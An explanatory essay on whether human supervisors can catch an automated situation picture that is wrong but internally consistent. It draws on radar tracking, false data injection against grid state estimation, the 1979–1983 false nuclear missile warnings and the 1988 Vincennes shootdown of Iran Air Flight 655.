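# Whether human supervisors can detect an automated situation picture that is wrong but internally consistent

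## How a picture can be wrong and still agree with itself

Air-defence crews, missile-warning officers and the commanders of warships make decisions about objects that they usually cannot see. Computers collect readings from radars and other sensors, exchange data with other units, and display the result on a screen as symbols, each with a position, a course and an identity. This display is the *situation picture*. The people who watch it are mostly *supervisors*, who monitor the automated system and can approve, stop or override its actions, but no longer plot aircraft or work out their speed themselves.

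Situation pictures often contain errors, and many errors produce noticeable signs, such as a jumping symbol, conflicting sensor readings or an alarm. Errors are harder to detect when the picture is wrong about the world but its parts are consistent with one another. Such a *self-consistent false picture* might show an airliner as an attacking jet, with a speed, heading and label that all fit an attacking jet. Nothing on the screen marks the error. Armed forces keep a person in the chain partly to catch the machine's mistakes, so it matters a good deal whether that person can catch this kind of error.

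### From radar return to decision

Suppose an airliner flies towards a ground-based air-defence battery. The battery's radar sends out a pulse. The delay of the echo gives the airliner's distance, and the direction of the antenna gives its bearing. An interrogator also sends a coded radio query, and the airliner's transponder replies with a code and a height. The computer combines these into a report that something with this code is at this place at this moment.

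Errors can enter already at this stage. A building or hillside can reflect the signal and produce a report of an aircraft that isn't there. Gertz's (1977) technical report on how computers process radar data for air traffic control has separate sections on false targets, "split" reports (two reports from one aircraft) and "fruit" (transponder replies to another radar's query).

Next the computer decides whether the report belongs to an aircraft it already follows. For each of these aircraft it keeps a *track*, a record of position, course and assigned identity. It predicts where each track should be at the antenna's next sweep and attaches the report that fits best. When two aircraft pass close to each other, the computer can attach each one's report to the other's track, or swap their codes, and both tracks then continue smoothly under the wrong identities. When no report arrives, the computer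 "coasts" the track by extrapolating, so the symbol keeps moving along its old line regardless of what the airliner is doing.

In many systems, the computer calculates the speed and heading on the screen from successive positions rather than measuring them separately. If it attaches a report to the wrong track, the calculated speed will be wrong too, but it will agree with the wrong positions.

Larger systems merge the output of several sensors. A technical document from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, lists the sources a processor may fuse into a single track for each aircraft: several types of radar, multilateration systems (which locate a transponder from the times at which its signal reaches different receivers), and receivers for ADS-B, a broadcast in which the aircraft transmits its own position. Fusion helps most when the sensors fail in different ways, but some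 sensors share a source. An interrogating radar and an ADS-B receiver both get an airliner's barometric height from equipment on board, so one faulty altimeter gives both the same wrong height. Fusion also adds its own errors because the computer has to match tracks from different sensors. McDonald, in an article on simulated military networks, warns that detection and tracking errors can "ripple through the correlation process", the matching step, and that a wrong match can leave several tracks for one object.

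The airliner now has a track but has not been identified. *Identification friend or foe* (IFF) equipment sends a coded query and reads the reply. A valid military reply is good evidence of a friend. A missing reply is much weaker evidence of a foe, because the transponder may be off, broken or set to the wrong code, and civil aircraft do not carry the military codes. Without a reply, the software or an operator classifies the object by its speed, altitude, direction and distance from an air route. If the track's speed is wrong, the classification is based on that error. Classification can also go wrong by itself. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that the American Patriot system misclassified two friendly aircraft as missiles in 2003.

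The battery then shares the track over a *data link*, a radio network that units use to exchange tracks and their own positions. Stevens, in *Single Integrated Air Picture*, names Link 16 as the main data link the US services use to build a common picture of everything in the air. Northrop Grumman's *Understanding Voice+Data Link Networking* describes these links as a means to distribute information that units have already processed from radar, IFF, self-reports and visual observation. A neighbouring unit therefore receives the track with its label attached, and usually cannot go back to the original echo to work out the identity afresh. One wrong label can appear on twenty screens within seconds, and a commander who calls a neighbouring unit to confirm it may only hear his own error repeated.

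The American programme for a single air picture listed "commonality" as a measure of quality separate from accuracy of position and accuracy of identity (Fairbairn, 2006). If every ship and battery shows the same airliner as a hostile fighter, they share a common picture, but it misidentifies the aircraft.

Finally, software ranks the tracks by the threat they pose and proposes a response. The French company Thales says that *SkyView*, a command system it sells to air forces, identifies air threats and proposes which weapons to assign to them. Such a program has no information about the airliner except the tracks in the computer, so its recommendation will match the display even when the display is wrong.

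The supervisor sees a hostile label, a fast approach, a high threat ranking and a proposal to fire. All four come from one mistake if the speed was wrong, the label followed from the speed, and the ranking and proposal followed from the label, even though they look like four separate reasons.

### Two kinds of check, and Mosier's distinction

A supervisor who doubts the picture can check it in two ways. A *consistency check* compares parts of the picture with one another, such as the height with the reported type of aircraft, the label with the course, or one radar with the other. An *outside check* compares the picture with information that did not pass through the same sensor, network or model. For example, she can telephone a civil air traffic controller who has the airliner on his own radar, or look out of the window.

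Whether a source counts as outside information depends on where the error is. A second radar counts if the first radar has failed, but it does not help if the error is in the software that merges data from the two, or in the map on which both sets of tracks appear.

Psychologists describe this with the terms *coherence* and *correspondence*, which come from philosophical theories of truth, as the *Introduction to the special issue* (2009) of the journal *Judgment and Decision Making* on the subject explains. The psychologist Kenneth Hammond applied the terms to human judgement, and Kathleen Mosier, who studies how pilots work with automation, applied them to the cockpit. In *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (2009), Mosier describes correspondence as accuracy, or whether a judgement matches the world. A pilot who judges the height of an obstacle by eye uses a correspondence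 strategy. Coherence is consistency, or whether the indications agree with each other and with what should be there at this stage of the flight. A pilot who compares the flight mode with the navigation display uses a coherence strategy.

Mosier claims that automation has moved pilots from the first strategy towards the second. Early airmail pilots followed railway tracks, and their aircraft carried a landing light tilted downwards so that they could see the rails at night. They avoided cloud because their senses failed them there. The artificial horizon, radio navigation, the moving map and the flight management computer later brought into the cockpit information that pilots used to judge through the windscreen. The crew of a modern airliner can fly from one airport to another with little or no outside view, and spend most of their time integrating what the displays show.

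Mosier does not regard this as a mistake. She argues that modern instruments are so reliable that a pilot who has made all the indications agree can normally trust them. Coherence becomes "a means to and a surrogate for correspondence". Pilots often have no alternative, because they cannot see outside in cloud. Mosier attributes many, perhaps most, errors of judgement in electronic cockpits to inconsistencies that the crew failed to notice, though she gives no count to support the proportion. Her main example is an Airbus A320 that flew into a mountainside on approach to Strasbourg in 1992. The crew apparently wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees and had entered "–33", but the aircraft was in a different mode, in which the same entry commands a descent of 3,300 feet per minute.

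Strasbourg is nearly the opposite of a self-consistent false picture, because the panel only looked coherent. The mode it showed contradicted the intended approach, and a crew that examined the panel closely enough could have found this without any outside information. Mosier's advice to analyse the displays rather than take them in at a glance is good for such cases, but it helps much less when the displays contain no inconsistency.

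Mosier's argument that agreement between instruments can stand in for accuracy holds only if the instruments are accurate whenever they agree. Air defence meets this condition less well than civil aviation. An altimeter in a well-maintained airliner comes close to meeting it, but a hostile label that software has inferred from a missing IFF reply and a rough speed does not. In war, an opponent may also be trying to mislead the sensors. Mosier allows for such failures, remarking that an electronically perfect landing does no good if a truck has stalled on the runway.

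In a study she reports with colleagues, pilots who met conflicting indications took longer to reach a diagnosis, looked at more information and double-checked more often. Time pressure cut this search short and made their diagnoses less accurate. Conflict on the display therefore prompts people to look further. A false picture that is self-consistent lacks that prompt, so the supervisor needs some other reason to start looking.

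### The algebra of an undetectable error

In *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) proved that an attacker could falsify the meter readings that reach a power grid's control centre without setting off the software that looks for bad readings.

A control centre does not measure the state of the grid directly. It receives readings from many meters and calculates from them the quantities that its engineers need, such as the voltage angle at each node of the network. In the linear approximation that Liu and colleagues use, the relation is

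z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of readings, x the list of unknown state variables and e the list of measurement errors. The matrix H, which follows from the layout of the grid and the electrical properties of its lines, converts a state into the readings it would produce. Because there are more meters than unknowns, the readings overlap, and the software can look for the estimate x̂ that fits them best. The difference between the actual readings and the fitted ones, z − Hx̂, is the *residual*. If its length exceeds a threshold, the software reports a bad measurement.

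This is a consistency check and nothing else. The computer compares the readings with one another, by way of the model H.

Now let someone add a list of false amounts, a, to the readings, and let them choose it so that a = Hc for some list of numbers c. The best estimate shifts from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

(z + a) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂ + (a − Hc) = z − Hx̂

The last bracket is zero, so the residual is unchanged. If the original readings passed the test, the false ones pass too, however large the attacker makes the error c.

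Three meters are enough to show how a picture can be wrong but internally consistent. They measure x1, x2, and the sum of the two. The true values of x1 and x2 are 10 and 20.

| Readings | Best estimate of x1 and x2 | Readings that would fit it | Length of residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30 | 10 and 20 | 10, 20, 30 | 0 |
| 10, 20, 36 | 12 and 22 | 12, 22, 34 | about 3.5 |
| 13, 20, 33 | 13 and 20 | 13, 20, 33 | 0 |

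If two meters read 10 and 20, and a third that should equal their sum reads 36, the residual shows a discrepancy of 6. The software cannot identify the faulty meter, because each reading differs from its fitted value by the same amount, 2. The operator learns that something is wrong but has to find the fault.

Readings of 13, 20 and 33 leave no residual. Here c is (3, 0) and a = Hc is (3, 0, 3), so the first meter and the sum are both 3 too high. Accurate meters would give the same readings if x1 were 13, so examining these readings, however carefully, cannot reveal that x1 is 10. Only a separate measurement of x1 exposes the error. A technician can find it by measuring the line with her own instrument, which reads 10, but not by looking up x1 on the control-room screen, which shows 13.

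Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker must know H, which grid operators do not publish, and must be able to alter readings from the right meters before they reach the computer. But in their simulations, the number of meters was sometimes small. In a standard test network with 1,122 meters, an attacker needed to control 10 meters in most cases to falsify one chosen state variable. Protecting some of the measurements would make this harder.

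An air picture is not a linear system with a fixed matrix, so the theorem's numbers should not be applied to it, but the reasoning behind the theorem still holds. A consistency check can reject only readings that no possible state of the world would produce. If a hostile jet on this course would have given the same symbols, speed and label, comparing them with each other cannot show that the aircraft is an airliner.

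### Three indications or one

People are still usually right to become more confident when several indications agree. Some arithmetic with invented figures helps show how much more confident they should be.

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 tracks is hostile, and that an indication turns up ten times as often with hostile aircraft as with others. The indication then has a *likelihood ratio* of 10. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, the new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The odds that a given track is hostile start at 1 to 999. One indication brings them to 10 to 999, a probability of about 1%. Three independent indications, each with a ratio of 10, bring them to 1,000 to 999, or about 50%.

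If the second and third indications are copies of the first, they add no evidence. Once the first existed, the copies would have appeared whether or not the aircraft was hostile, so their likelihood ratio is 1. The probability that the aircraft is hostile stays at about 1%. A supervisor who treats the copies as separate evidence will overestimate it by a factor of about fifty.

Indications are "independent" here if, for an aircraft of a given true identity, the presence of one makes the others neither more nor less likely. Indications that are not independent can still look separate. For example, an airliner whose transponder has failed gives no civil code. The computer cannot match it to a flight plan, because the matching uses the code, and it appears as unidentified in the neighbouring unit's picture, because that unit received the track over the data link. The failed transponder caused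 all three entries, even though they appear on two screens.

If the second and third indications share only part of their source with the first, each might have a likelihood ratio of 2 once the first is known, and the probability is then about 4%. To tell which of these figures is closest to the truth, a supervisor has to know where each indication came from, and a display that shows only the finished label leaves that out.

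### What the supervisor contributes

*Situation awareness* is the most general of three terms human-factors researchers use for what happens at the console. Hawley quotes a definition by Mica Endsley and her colleagues with three levels, in which a person perceives the elements of the environment, comprehends what they mean, and projects what they will do in the near future. For the battery's supervisor, this means noticing the track, understanding that it may be an attack, and foreseeing that it will be overhead in four minutes. Because the definition concerns the environment rather than the screen, a supervisor with a false but self-consistent picture can read every symbol correctly, draw the right inference from the symbols, and project their movement without error, yet still have no awareness of the airliner.

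*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to miss what the system fails to report, without weighing other available evidence. Mosier describes it as using automated information in place of one's own watchful search. *Complacency* is checking an automated system less often than its actual reliability warrants. Rare checks alone don't prove complacency, because a sensible person with other work to do won't inspect a system every minute if it almost never fails. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental research, links complacency to this same situation, where manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention.

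In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues connect automation bias with wrong advice and complacency with missing advice, whereas the broader definition of automation bias covers both. The broader definition is more useful for air defence, where the same system may label one aircraft wrongly and fail to show another. Laboratory studies have measured how often people miss such failures.

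Both terms imply a criticism, so they fit only a supervisor who had other evidence within reach and time to use it, but did not use it. Crews do sometimes trust the machine too much, but making that charge after an accident requires showing that a more sceptical crew would have had evidence to check the machine against.

Evidence must also show that the picture really was consistent, because accidental errors rarely produce a perfectly consistent one. An attacker can choose errors that satisfy a = Hc, but accidental errors would do so only by chance. In the three-meter example, a fault in any one meter always breaks the sum, and two unrelated faults would have to match exactly to preserve it. Liu and colleagues note that good and bad measurements usually conflict, which is why engineers rely on the residual test.

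Wrong pictures that are nearly consistent are more common, for two reasons. First, any test must tolerate some disagreement, or ordinary noise would keep setting it off. Suppose that each of the three meters has a normal error with a standard deviation of 1, and that the engineers accept false alarms 5% of the time. The threshold for the residual is then about 1.96. Readings of 10, 20 and 33 contradict each other, but the residual is only about 1.73, so no alarm sounds. Second, some readings are copied or computed from others. If the third "meter" is a line of code that adds the first two readings, a single fault in the first meter can produce 13, 20 and 33, which agree without anyone altering the other readings. Much of an air picture is built this way, with speeds computed from positions and labels computed from speeds.

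Whether a picture was consistent has to be established separately for each accident. A contradiction may have appeared on the main display, on a secondary page that nobody had open, or nowhere in the system. Classifying an incident requires knowing what was wrong, what the operators saw, what information they could get from outside the picture, and how much time they had.

Recordings are better evidence of what operators saw than their memories are. In simulator studies by Mosier and her colleagues, pilots shut down an engine after a fire warning and later "remembered" several other confirming indications that had never been present.

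## The false missile warnings of 1979, 1980 and 1983

In November 1979, June 1980 and September 1983, computers showed American or Soviet officers a nuclear attack that was not happening, and each time the officers rejected it. These are the best-known cases of supervisors catching a false picture, and people often cite them as proof that human supervision is a reliable safeguard. The American alarms are well documented. Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote to President Carter about them within two weeks, and two senators and the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, later investigated. Most public information about the Soviet alarm comes from recollections that appeared about a decade or more afterwards.

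### Two routes to the same officer

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes the American system as it stood that year. Satellites detected the heat of a burning rocket motor shortly after launch, and ground radars detected the missile itself some minutes later. The two kinds of sensor respond to different physical effects, so something that causes a false reading in one is unlikely to cause one in the other.

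The satellites, and the radar that watched for missiles fired from submarines, sent their data straight to four command posts: NORAD in Colorado; the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which controlled the bombers; the command centre in the Pentagon; and a reserve centre in Maryland. NORAD also received the data from all the other radars, analysed everything together and sent its results to the other three posts. An officer at SAC therefore had two displays that would show a submarine attack, one fed directly by the sensors and one by NORAD. From his seat, he could use the direct display to check for errors introduced by NORAD's computers.

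### November 1979: a test on the live screens

On 9 November 1979 a simulated Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live warning display. NORAD was testing its new computers with software that simulated an attack, and the output reached the operational display in a way that NORAD could not afterwards reproduce. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified papers with commentary, rejects newspaper reports that someone had loaded the wrong training tape. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer, but there was no money for it. After the alarm it got a separate test facility, which cost $16 million according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

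The officers saw a simulated attack designed to look real. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, describes it as the unmistakable signature of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. The same attack appeared on screens at SAC and the Pentagon, but only because NORAD's computers automatically passed on the false warning.

In a memorandum to Carter, released with its cover notes as Odom, Brzezinski and Brown's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Brown explained how officers discovered the error. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false. Within sixty seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon, who received sensor data directly, noticed details that would have been impossible in a real mass attack. NORAD's staff began to have doubts after about a minute. The satellites, their transmission lines and the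 radars were all working normally. The satellites showed no launches, and the radars had detected no submarine-launched missiles, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 of them on their way.

It mattered that the officers knew the sensors were working, because a blank sensor display is evidence against an attack only if the sensor is on and connected and would have detected the attack by then. Brown mentions no contradiction within the false display. Of the three cases, this one comes closest to a self-consistent false picture, and the officers exposed it with an outside check.

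By Brown's account, the warning was conclusively judged false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives three minutes for the test data and eight for NORAD's assessment that no attack was under way. The two accounts may refer to different decisions. Ten fighters and, without the president aboard, the aircraft from which he would command a nuclear war had taken off before the matter was settled.

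Accounts differ on whether nuclear forces reacted. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, writes that missile crews went to their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had received an order to raise their alert. He wrote soon after the event and had access to the commands involved, but he also wanted to show that the system had worked.

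### June 1980: displays that disagreed

NORAD continuously sent messages to the other command posts to confirm that the lines were open. These messages had the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. In May and June 1980 a faulty chip in the communications equipment replaced some of these zeros with 2s at random, so that 000 could become 002, 200 or 220.

Only NORAD's outgoing messages were wrong. Its own display received data by another route and never showed a false missile, as Brown reported to Carter on 7 June in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). NORAD also could not see what it was sending to the others.

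The fault first showed on 28 May, when SAC's display reported 2,020 missiles for six seconds and the reserve centre's reported 9,000. Nobody took alert measures. On 3 June it lasted half an hour. Pavel Podvig, a researcher on nuclear forces, pieced the events together from the declassified papers in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). The papers disagree on some points, but the main readings were these:

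| Time on 3 June (Eastern) | SAC display | Pentagon display |
|---|---|---|
| 02:25 | 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 after eighteen seconds | no threat |
| about 02:29 | clear | no threat |
| 02:31 | 2,020 intercontinental missiles | no threat |
| 02:37 | not recorded | 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| soon after 02:39 | not recorded | probably 220 intercontinental missiles, all of which had already landed |

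Air Force personnel gave Hart and Goldwater three reasons for rejecting these data: no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers did not follow a pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts had different numbers. The last two are consistency checks, and they were enough to show that the displays were broken. *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper (Budura, 1980), lists the same signs for all the episodes: sudden large counts, and readings that differed by place and time.

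A broken display does not rule out an attack, just as the conflicting meter readings did not show which meter was wrong. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the same officers could have dealt with a real attack that began with stray data. On 3 June, the sensor readings settled the matter. A fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980), Carter's national security adviser, circulated two days later confirms that the sensors wired directly to the command posts gave no sign of hostile missiles. According to Brown, these readings were on the same boards as the false ones, and the duty officers knew from the beginning that the alarm was probably false.

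The outside check was weaker for the 2,020 intercontinental missiles. The display attributed them to radars whose data reached SAC only through NORAD, so SAC had no direct radar reading of its own. It still had satellite data, which should have shown 2,020 launches several minutes earlier. Hart and Goldwater also report that SAC telephoned NORAD at the start and learned that NORAD had no sign of a launch, though Podvig found no other account that mentions this call.

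*False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980) puts the time taken to recognise the error at two to three minutes, but SAC's alert lasted 33 minutes. Within two minutes SAC had ordered its crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines, because its duty officer had instructions to do so on any indication of an attack. Twenty-four minutes into the episode, although staff at every command post were convinced that the data were false, the Pentagon's duty officer called a Threat Assessment Conference, which brings in senior commanders. This led the Pacific Command to launch its airborne command post, which stayed up for several hours.

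Three days later NORAD ran the equipment in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false missiles came back. A software trap installed after the first alarm failed to stop them. SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again. After three and a half minutes NORAD formally reported that there was no attack, but SAC stayed on alert for 17 minutes.

Podvig concludes from this that a human in the loop guarantees very little. The officers could see that the sensors were clear, yet they still worked through their checklists in response to a display of random numbers. Hart and Goldwater regard the conference as a way of closing the incident and informing everyone, which Podvig finds far too generous. They also defend SAC's first step, starting the bombers' engines, as prudent. This is reasonable, because the step is reversible and bombers that wait for certainty may not get off the ground.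 An officer can order it while thinking the alarm is probably false, so the order does not show that the display fooled him. The last 13 minutes of the second alert are harder to justify, because the officers' conference had ended and the fault was already known.

The remedies covered both the chip and the way warnings were checked. NORAD added a display of its own outgoing messages and stopped using the attack format for line tests. SAC's duty officer received new instructions to compare NORAD's data, under most conditions, with data directly from the sensors before alerting the crews. That comparison had exposed the false alarm, but it had not been part of the procedure until then.

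### September 1983: Petrov and the Oko satellites

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the control centre south of Moscow for Oko, a satellite system that watched the American missile fields for the heat of a launch. The system reported one launch and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflected off high clouds at an angle that made it look like rocket flames to the satellite.

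This error arose in the sensor's reading, earlier in the warning process than either American error. Petrov recalled that the reports had passed nearly thirty levels of automatic verification and were given the highest reliability rating. If so, those checks all worked on the same reflected light, so their agreement could not expose the error.

In interviews from the 1990s onwards, Petrov gave several reasons for his decision. He had learned to expect an American first strike with hundreds of missiles, so an attack with five made no sense to him. He thought that the satellite system had gone into service before it was ready. He also had no corroboration of the launches, since the operators who watched the satellite's visual images had seen no missiles and the ground radars had detected none.

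Treating the small number of missiles as a sign of a false alarm relied on beliefs about the enemy, not on any instrument. The reasoning was good that night, but in November 1979 it would have supported the false warning, because the display showed the massive attack that officers expected. It would also have been a poor guide if someone had launched a few missiles by accident.

The blank radars are weaker evidence of a false alarm than they seem, because radar cannot detect a missile below the horizon. By the National Security Archive's figures, American satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes' warning of an attack and early-warning radars about 15, a gap of ten minutes or more. Petrov is usually said to have decided after about five minutes that the alarm was false. If the Soviet gap was similar, the radars would have been blank at that moment in a real attack too, and could confirm his judgement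 only later.

It is uncertain how far Petrov relied on each reason. The alarm became public in the 1990s through the memoirs of Yury Votintsev, the retired general who had commanded the Soviet missile-defence forces. The memoirs support the claims that the alarm happened and that Petrov reported it as false, but the only evidence for his reasoning is his own later account. He said his superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep the log during the alarm, so he did not claim to have written his reasons down at the time. In some interviews he described a gut feeling and roughly even odds, and he said he had never been certain. Even honest recollections of this kind should be treated with caution, because the pilots in Mosier's simulator "remembered" warnings that had never appeared.

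Petrov did not control any missiles either; his task was to report to the people who would have had to decide. Podvig approvingly cites him as the officer who concluded that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles, but adds that the story is "a bit more complicated".

### How much the successes prove

In June 1980, Brown wrote to Carter that the human safeguards would catch every false alert, whatever its cause. Hart and Goldwater made more cautious claims about the future, but they too credited "the human part" with evaluating the false data correctly.

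Supervisors correctly rejected all four alarms, counting 3 and 6 June separately, but four successes are weak evidence that the safeguard is reliable. If the alarms were independent, a safeguard that failed one time in five would still succeed four times in a row about 41% of the time. The two June alarms were not independent, so the evidence is weaker still.

The sample also contains no real attack. Between January 1979 and June 1980 the command posts held 3,703 routine conferences about satellite detections and sensor changes, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. An officer who answered "false alarm" every time would have had a perfect record. The successes therefore show that officers can reject a false warning, but not that they can distinguish it from a true one. Brown told Carter that repeated false alarms must not lead anyone to ignore a real one.

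Another objection is *survivorship*, the distortion that arises when only the cases that went well are left to study. If a false alarm had led to a nuclear war, there might be no archive or historians left to record it. If every failure ended that way, the record would contain only successes whatever the true failure rate, so it could not be used to estimate that rate. The objection is sound but covers only the worst outcome. Senior commanders and the president stood between a mistaken duty officer and a launch. If an officer had believed a false warning for twenty minutes in 1975, there would probably have been survivors and a record of the mistake.

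Records of such smaller failures are incomplete. NORAD's spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater that computers or communications equipment sent out false information perhaps two or three times a year, but nobody recorded these errors before June 1980, so we don't know how quickly officers recognized them. The well-known cases are a poor sample because they are the ones that reached the newspapers or a memoir.

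Peacetime also made the warnings easier to judge correctly. Suppose, using invented figures, that a warning is a thousand times as likely during an attack as without one. If the chance of an attack was one in a million beforehand, the warning raises it to about 0.1%. If a crisis had already brought that chance to one in a hundred, the same warning raises it to about 91%. A sensible officer would dismiss the warning in the first case and believe it in the second. The political scientist Scott Sagan, as summarised by the National Security Archive, argues along these lines that the American false alarms could have gone worse during a confrontation, or if Soviet missile tests had happened at the same time. Crews who must decide within minutes under attack, like that of the cruiser USS Gettysburg in 2024, face odds like those in the second case.

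This objection applies less to Petrov's decision than to the American ones, because he had less to check the warning against and relations with Washington were very bad. A Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Of these cases, his is the best argument for human judgement but has the weakest evidence.

In the American cases, much of the credit belongs to the engineers who had given the command posts a second, direct feed from the sensors. The officers still had to check that feed and believe it over the alarm, which they did quickly. But each false picture conflicted with other information they could see. In 1979 it conflicted with the satellite and radar data, and in June 1980 it conflicted both with that data and with what other command posts showed.

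That line helps less when the sensor itself is wrong. On 3 October 1979, a radar in Oregon detected an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit and reported it as a missile launched from a submarine. The direct display would have repeated the error. Only a different sensor could have revealed it, and a submarine's missile leaves little time to check one. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* describes what seems to be the same alarm. William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, took the call from the Pentagon and later said it had made him wonder how to use the "remaining four or five minutes".

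## USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew had mistaken a climbing Airbus for an F-14 fighter diving towards their ship. The ship's computers tracked the airliner correctly, unlike NORAD's computers in the false missile alarms, but the crew misinterpreted largely accurate data.

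The main source is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Rear Admiral William Fogarty led it, and two superiors, General George Crist and Admiral William Crowe, added comments. Fogarty's team compared the witnesses' memories with tapes from Aegis, the ship's combat system, which recorded each track's position, speed, altitude and IFF replies second by second. Dotterway's Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (1992), compares Fogarty's conclusions with the account of the ship's captain, Will Rogers, whom she interviewed.

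### Seven minutes

The Vincennes opened fire on Iranian gunboats at 10:13 local time. Four minutes later, Flight 655 took off for Dubai, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civil and military aircraft shared. Iran had moved at least one F-14 there the week before, and on each of the two previous days an F-14 had begun a patrol at 10:30. Intelligence had warned American ships of a possible attack over the 4 July weekend. Under standing orders, crews labelled every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy".

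IFF equipment sends its queries in several modes. Only military aircraft normally reply in Mode II, while civil and military aircraft both reply in Mode III. The airliner replied in Mode III, with the code 6760, from take-off until the missiles hit it.

| Local time | Recorded distance (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude (feet) | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 | 900 | Some operators later recalled hearing "F-14" on an internal voice circuit |
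| 10:18 | 44 | 2,500 | The identification supervisor checked the airline schedule; the track number changed from 4474 to 4131 |
| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 | The supervisor saw a Mode II reply and reported a possible F-14 |
| 10:21 | 29 | 7,000 | The ship told its headquarters that an F-14 was approaching |
| 10:22 | 20 | 10,000 | Rogers held his fire; some operators remembered a descent starting |
| 10:23 | 16 | 11,230 | Operators reported a descent |
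| 10:24 | 12 | 12,370 | Rogers turned the firing key at five seconds past the minute |

The missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, eight miles from the ship. Rogers had known of a possible threat for about four minutes, and Crist put Rogers's actual decision time at less than one minute.

The Mode II reply was the first apparently hard evidence that the aircraft was a fighter. The identification supervisor read IFF replies on a separate indicator, which he had pointed at the airliner as it left the runway. This indicator receives replies from the distance the operator sets and does not follow the aircraft. Fogarty concluded that the supervisor left the setting unchanged for almost 90 seconds, so the indicator picked up a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. Atmospheric conditions that morning carried radio signals unusually far. Intelligence had linked the reply's code, 1100,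 to Iranian F-14s. Aegis, which matches replies to tracks, never recorded a Mode II reply from the airliner.

The supervisor had also checked the airline schedule, which did not depend on the ship's sensors and listed Flight 655. This check could have exposed the error, but he did not match the aircraft to the flight, so the check seemed to confirm the error instead. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes his failure to find the flight to the dark control room, a time-zone difference and the late departure. Dotterway writes that he ruled the flight out because it was late.

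Another operator then labeled the track "F-14" on the large screens in front of Rogers. The captain's main display now had the wrong identity for the aircraft, although the radar data behind it were right. Aegis, unlike the Army's Patriot system, did not identify types of aircraft by itself. The screens showed position, course and speed, but could not show altitude in real time.

Once the label was in place, weak evidence seemed to support it. The airliner was three or four miles from the centre line of its air corridor, which Rogers thought unusual, but the corridor was twenty miles wide. It also did not answer repeated warnings on two distress frequencies. Ships arriving in the Gulf had been told in a briefing that neither Iranian nor commercial aircraft would answer on the military frequency, so silence there was about equally likely from either. Silence on the international frequency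 was stronger evidence, but Fogarty found that the warnings did not make clear which aircraft the ship was addressing.

Some people had doubts. One officer jumped up and told Rogers that the aircraft was a "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial flight, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. Rogers had permission to fire at 20 miles but waited because his ship had detected no fighter radar.

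### A descent that the radar never recorded

The airliner did not descend before the missiles hit it. The ship's radio warnings, which the crew recorded, gave the airliner's altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000. Yet the operator who broadcast on the military frequency later said that the aircraft had started to descend when it was between 25 and 20 miles away.

The most insistent reports came from the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed track data to the ship's commanders. He called out a falling altitude and rising speed whenever the voice circuit was free, and was reportedly yelling by the end, although the readout on his console would have shown the altitude rising. Rogers's adviser on air warfare had the same readout but passed the reports on as fact. The adviser told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything", because he had reacted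 to people he knew to be reliable. Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats and did not normally use his own readout.

A consistency check would have caught this error, because the spoken reports contradicted the altitude shown on the consoles. Crist wrote that a quick look at the adviser's readout would have shown the altitude increasing. The adviser also had more time to look by Crist's account than by Crowe's. Crist placed the false reports in the last minute and forty seconds, while Crowe allowed only 20 to 30 seconds between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire.

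Fogarty asked two Navy medical specialists why the crew's memories differed so much from the tapes. They proposed *scenario fulfillment*, in which a person who is convinced of a story unconsciously makes new information fit it. The coordinator was certain that an F-14 was approaching and ignoring warnings. In that state, they wrote, "the mind may reject incongruent data" and favour misperceptions that keep the story consistent. Fogarty added that the coordinator, who thought the officer in charge of his section was weak, had in effect become its leader, so others accepted what he said.

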